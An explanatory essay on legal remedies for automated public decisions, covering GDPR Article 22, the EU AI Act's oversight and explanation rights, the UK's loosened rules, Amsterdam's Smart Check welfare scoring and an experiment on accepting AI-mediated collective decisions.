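Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right appears to address the objection that AI is not human, but it has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards mostly address the objection that AI is unaccountable.

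Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, can still apply when a human is nominally involved. In the 2023 Schufa case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025, the court ruled that the GDPR also gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision was made, mainly so that they can contest it. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that this right covers only fully automated decisions, whereas courts mostly use AI to assist judges.

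Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of that gap. When an organization uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a significant decision, the person affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final decision. This answers only the part of an accountability objection that concerns the reasons for a decision.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), and override or stop the system. The article is mainly about errors and other harms, and it gives people affected by a decision no right to speak to the overseer, so it does little for someone who wants a hearing.

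*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) finds that the Act only partly supports the aims people have for oversight, such as accountability and empathy, and criticises it for not specifying how long oversight should take. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the Act makes a system's provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, although many causes of the bias lie in how the organisation using the system arranges the work.

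These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, hiring and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it is unclear how much people can use it before December 2027.

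Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations use software to make most kinds of significant decision without meaningful human involvement, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, have a human intervene and contest the result. These safeguards address objections about accountability, but the law offers little to someone who objects to a machine making the first decision.

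Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, judges that Article 22's right has failed at everything it was meant to do, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. The paper proposes involving humans before, after and above the loop, instead of a general right to a human in it. People could, for example, help set a system's rules, contest its decisions and supervise the agency that runs it.

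### Matching remedies to objections

Each remedy answers some complaints about AI authority and leaves others untouched.

| Remedy | What it answers | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the person's own case | Accountability objection | Low per letter, once the system can produce them | The reason sounds right but did not cause the decision |
| Hearing before the decision | Accountability objection | Staff time, or a system that can follow an argument | Nothing the person says can change the result |
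| Appeal with power to reverse | Accountability objection and errors | Reviewers' time, and delay for the claimant | Few people appeal, or the agency keeps using a rule that it loses on |
| Named official who must answer | Accountability objection | Training, and real authority over the system | The official takes the blame for other people's choices |
| Published error rates | Errors | Regular audits | A low average hides a high rate for one group |
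| Human decider for some cases | Agent objection | The most staff time, and more errors if the machine is better | The human copies the machine |

Tasioulas gives an example of how the reason given for a decision can mislead. A system that learned to tell wolves from huskies in pictures turned out to be relying on whether there was snow. If it had cited the animals' ears, its explanation would have sounded sensible but been false. Someone who appeals against a false reason may win the argument without finding the error. An agency can check for this by changing the fact cited in a decision letter, rerunning the case and seeing whether the decision changes.

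An agency could publish its error rate without checking every case. If about 10% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of roughly 860 is enough to measure the rate to within two percentage points, even if the agency decides a million cases. At Nevada's old pace of three hours a ruling, checking the sample would take about 2,600 hours, or less than a year's full-time work for two officials. The auditors should decide each case before they see the machine's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. To measure the error rate for a particular group as precisely, they would need a sample of about the same size from that group.

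An agency cannot afford human deciders everywhere, so it has to choose where to use them. Dignity arguments apply best to decisions that could take away someone's liberty or livelihood and that leave real room for judgement. For other decisions, letting people opt for a human would respect objections to a non-human decider at lower cost, provided the wait is short enough for people without savings.

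### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Safeguards for a final decision can miss harm done earlier. Amsterdam's Smart Check gave each welfare application a risk score based on municipal records, such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, according to the Max Planck Society. It labelled high-scoring applications "research-worthy" and sent them to staff for extra scrutiny.

The system therefore had human review from the start and did not refuse anyone by itself. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications have a serious problem, and the system flags 100 applications, 30 of which have such a problem. Even if staff then judge every file perfectly and wrongly refuse no one, they will have investigated 70 people for no good reason, because their review begins only after the system has flagged someone.

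Most of the usual legal protections would not help those 70 people either. Article 22 might not apply, because officials made the decisions after their own enquiries. An applicant who eventually gets the benefit has no refusal to appeal against. If the 70 are mostly immigrants or women, as the Max Planck Society's account of Smart Check suggests they could be, the unfairness would not show up in the refusal figures.

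Better safeguards would apply to the flag itself. The city could tell applicants by letter which record had raised suspicion and let them correct it before an investigation began. It could also publish how often it wrongly flagged people in each group, and a named official with the power to suspend the system could answer for those figures. These safeguards address errors or objections about accountability, but they would not satisfy someone who objects to a machine singling people out at all.

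The city could meet that objection to the agent by choosing applications at random, but it would find fewer problems. In the invented example, checking 100 applications at random would find about 5 of the 50 problem applications and put 95 people through needless investigations. Checking the 100 that the system picks would find 30 and put 70 people through needless investigations. Random checks would at least spread the burden evenly, which may matter more to people who expect a system to pick them out.

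Outside pressure stopped Smart Check. The Max Planck Society reports that the city suspended it after criticism from advocacy groups, legal scholars and researchers, and that an evaluation then confirmed significant shortcomings. The researchers who ran the Society's welfare surveys want agencies to involve vulnerable groups in developing such systems. The surveys support this, because people who do not claim benefits were poor at guessing what claimants would accept.

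### Accepting a decision that goes against you

Even a fair procedure leaves some people disappointed, and political scientists call their willingness to accept the result as legitimate "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested what increases this consent in an experiment with 181 people in the United States. The experiment took place no earlier than April 2025, when OpenAI released one of the models used in it.

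Participants voted on three proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and each time learned that the result had gone against them. AI gathered and presented people's views but did not make the decision. Some participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Some saw an interactive display that arranged other people by how strongly the AI predicted they would support the proposal, and could listen to those people describe their experiences. Others got both or neither.

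The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was reached by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the result also seemed to rise by 0.34, though this is less certain (p = 0.06). The interview raised people's sense of being heard by 0.51 but did not significantly increase their trust. Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing.

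Having a say was evidently not enough to make people feel heard. One participant who had given an interview but not seen the display said they would feel heard only if the result went their way. If the same holds for individual claims, a refusal letter that responds to what the applicant said may do more to help them accept the decision than a longer hearing would. But this extrapolates a long way from votes on policy in which nobody stood to lose anything.

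The display that increased trust was also misleading. The researchers chose which people each participant saw so that the display would match the result. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. One participant suspected that the vote percentages were not real, but hearing their own recording among the others reassured them. A government could use selected testimony in the same way, and the public could detect it only if someone independent could see all the responses.
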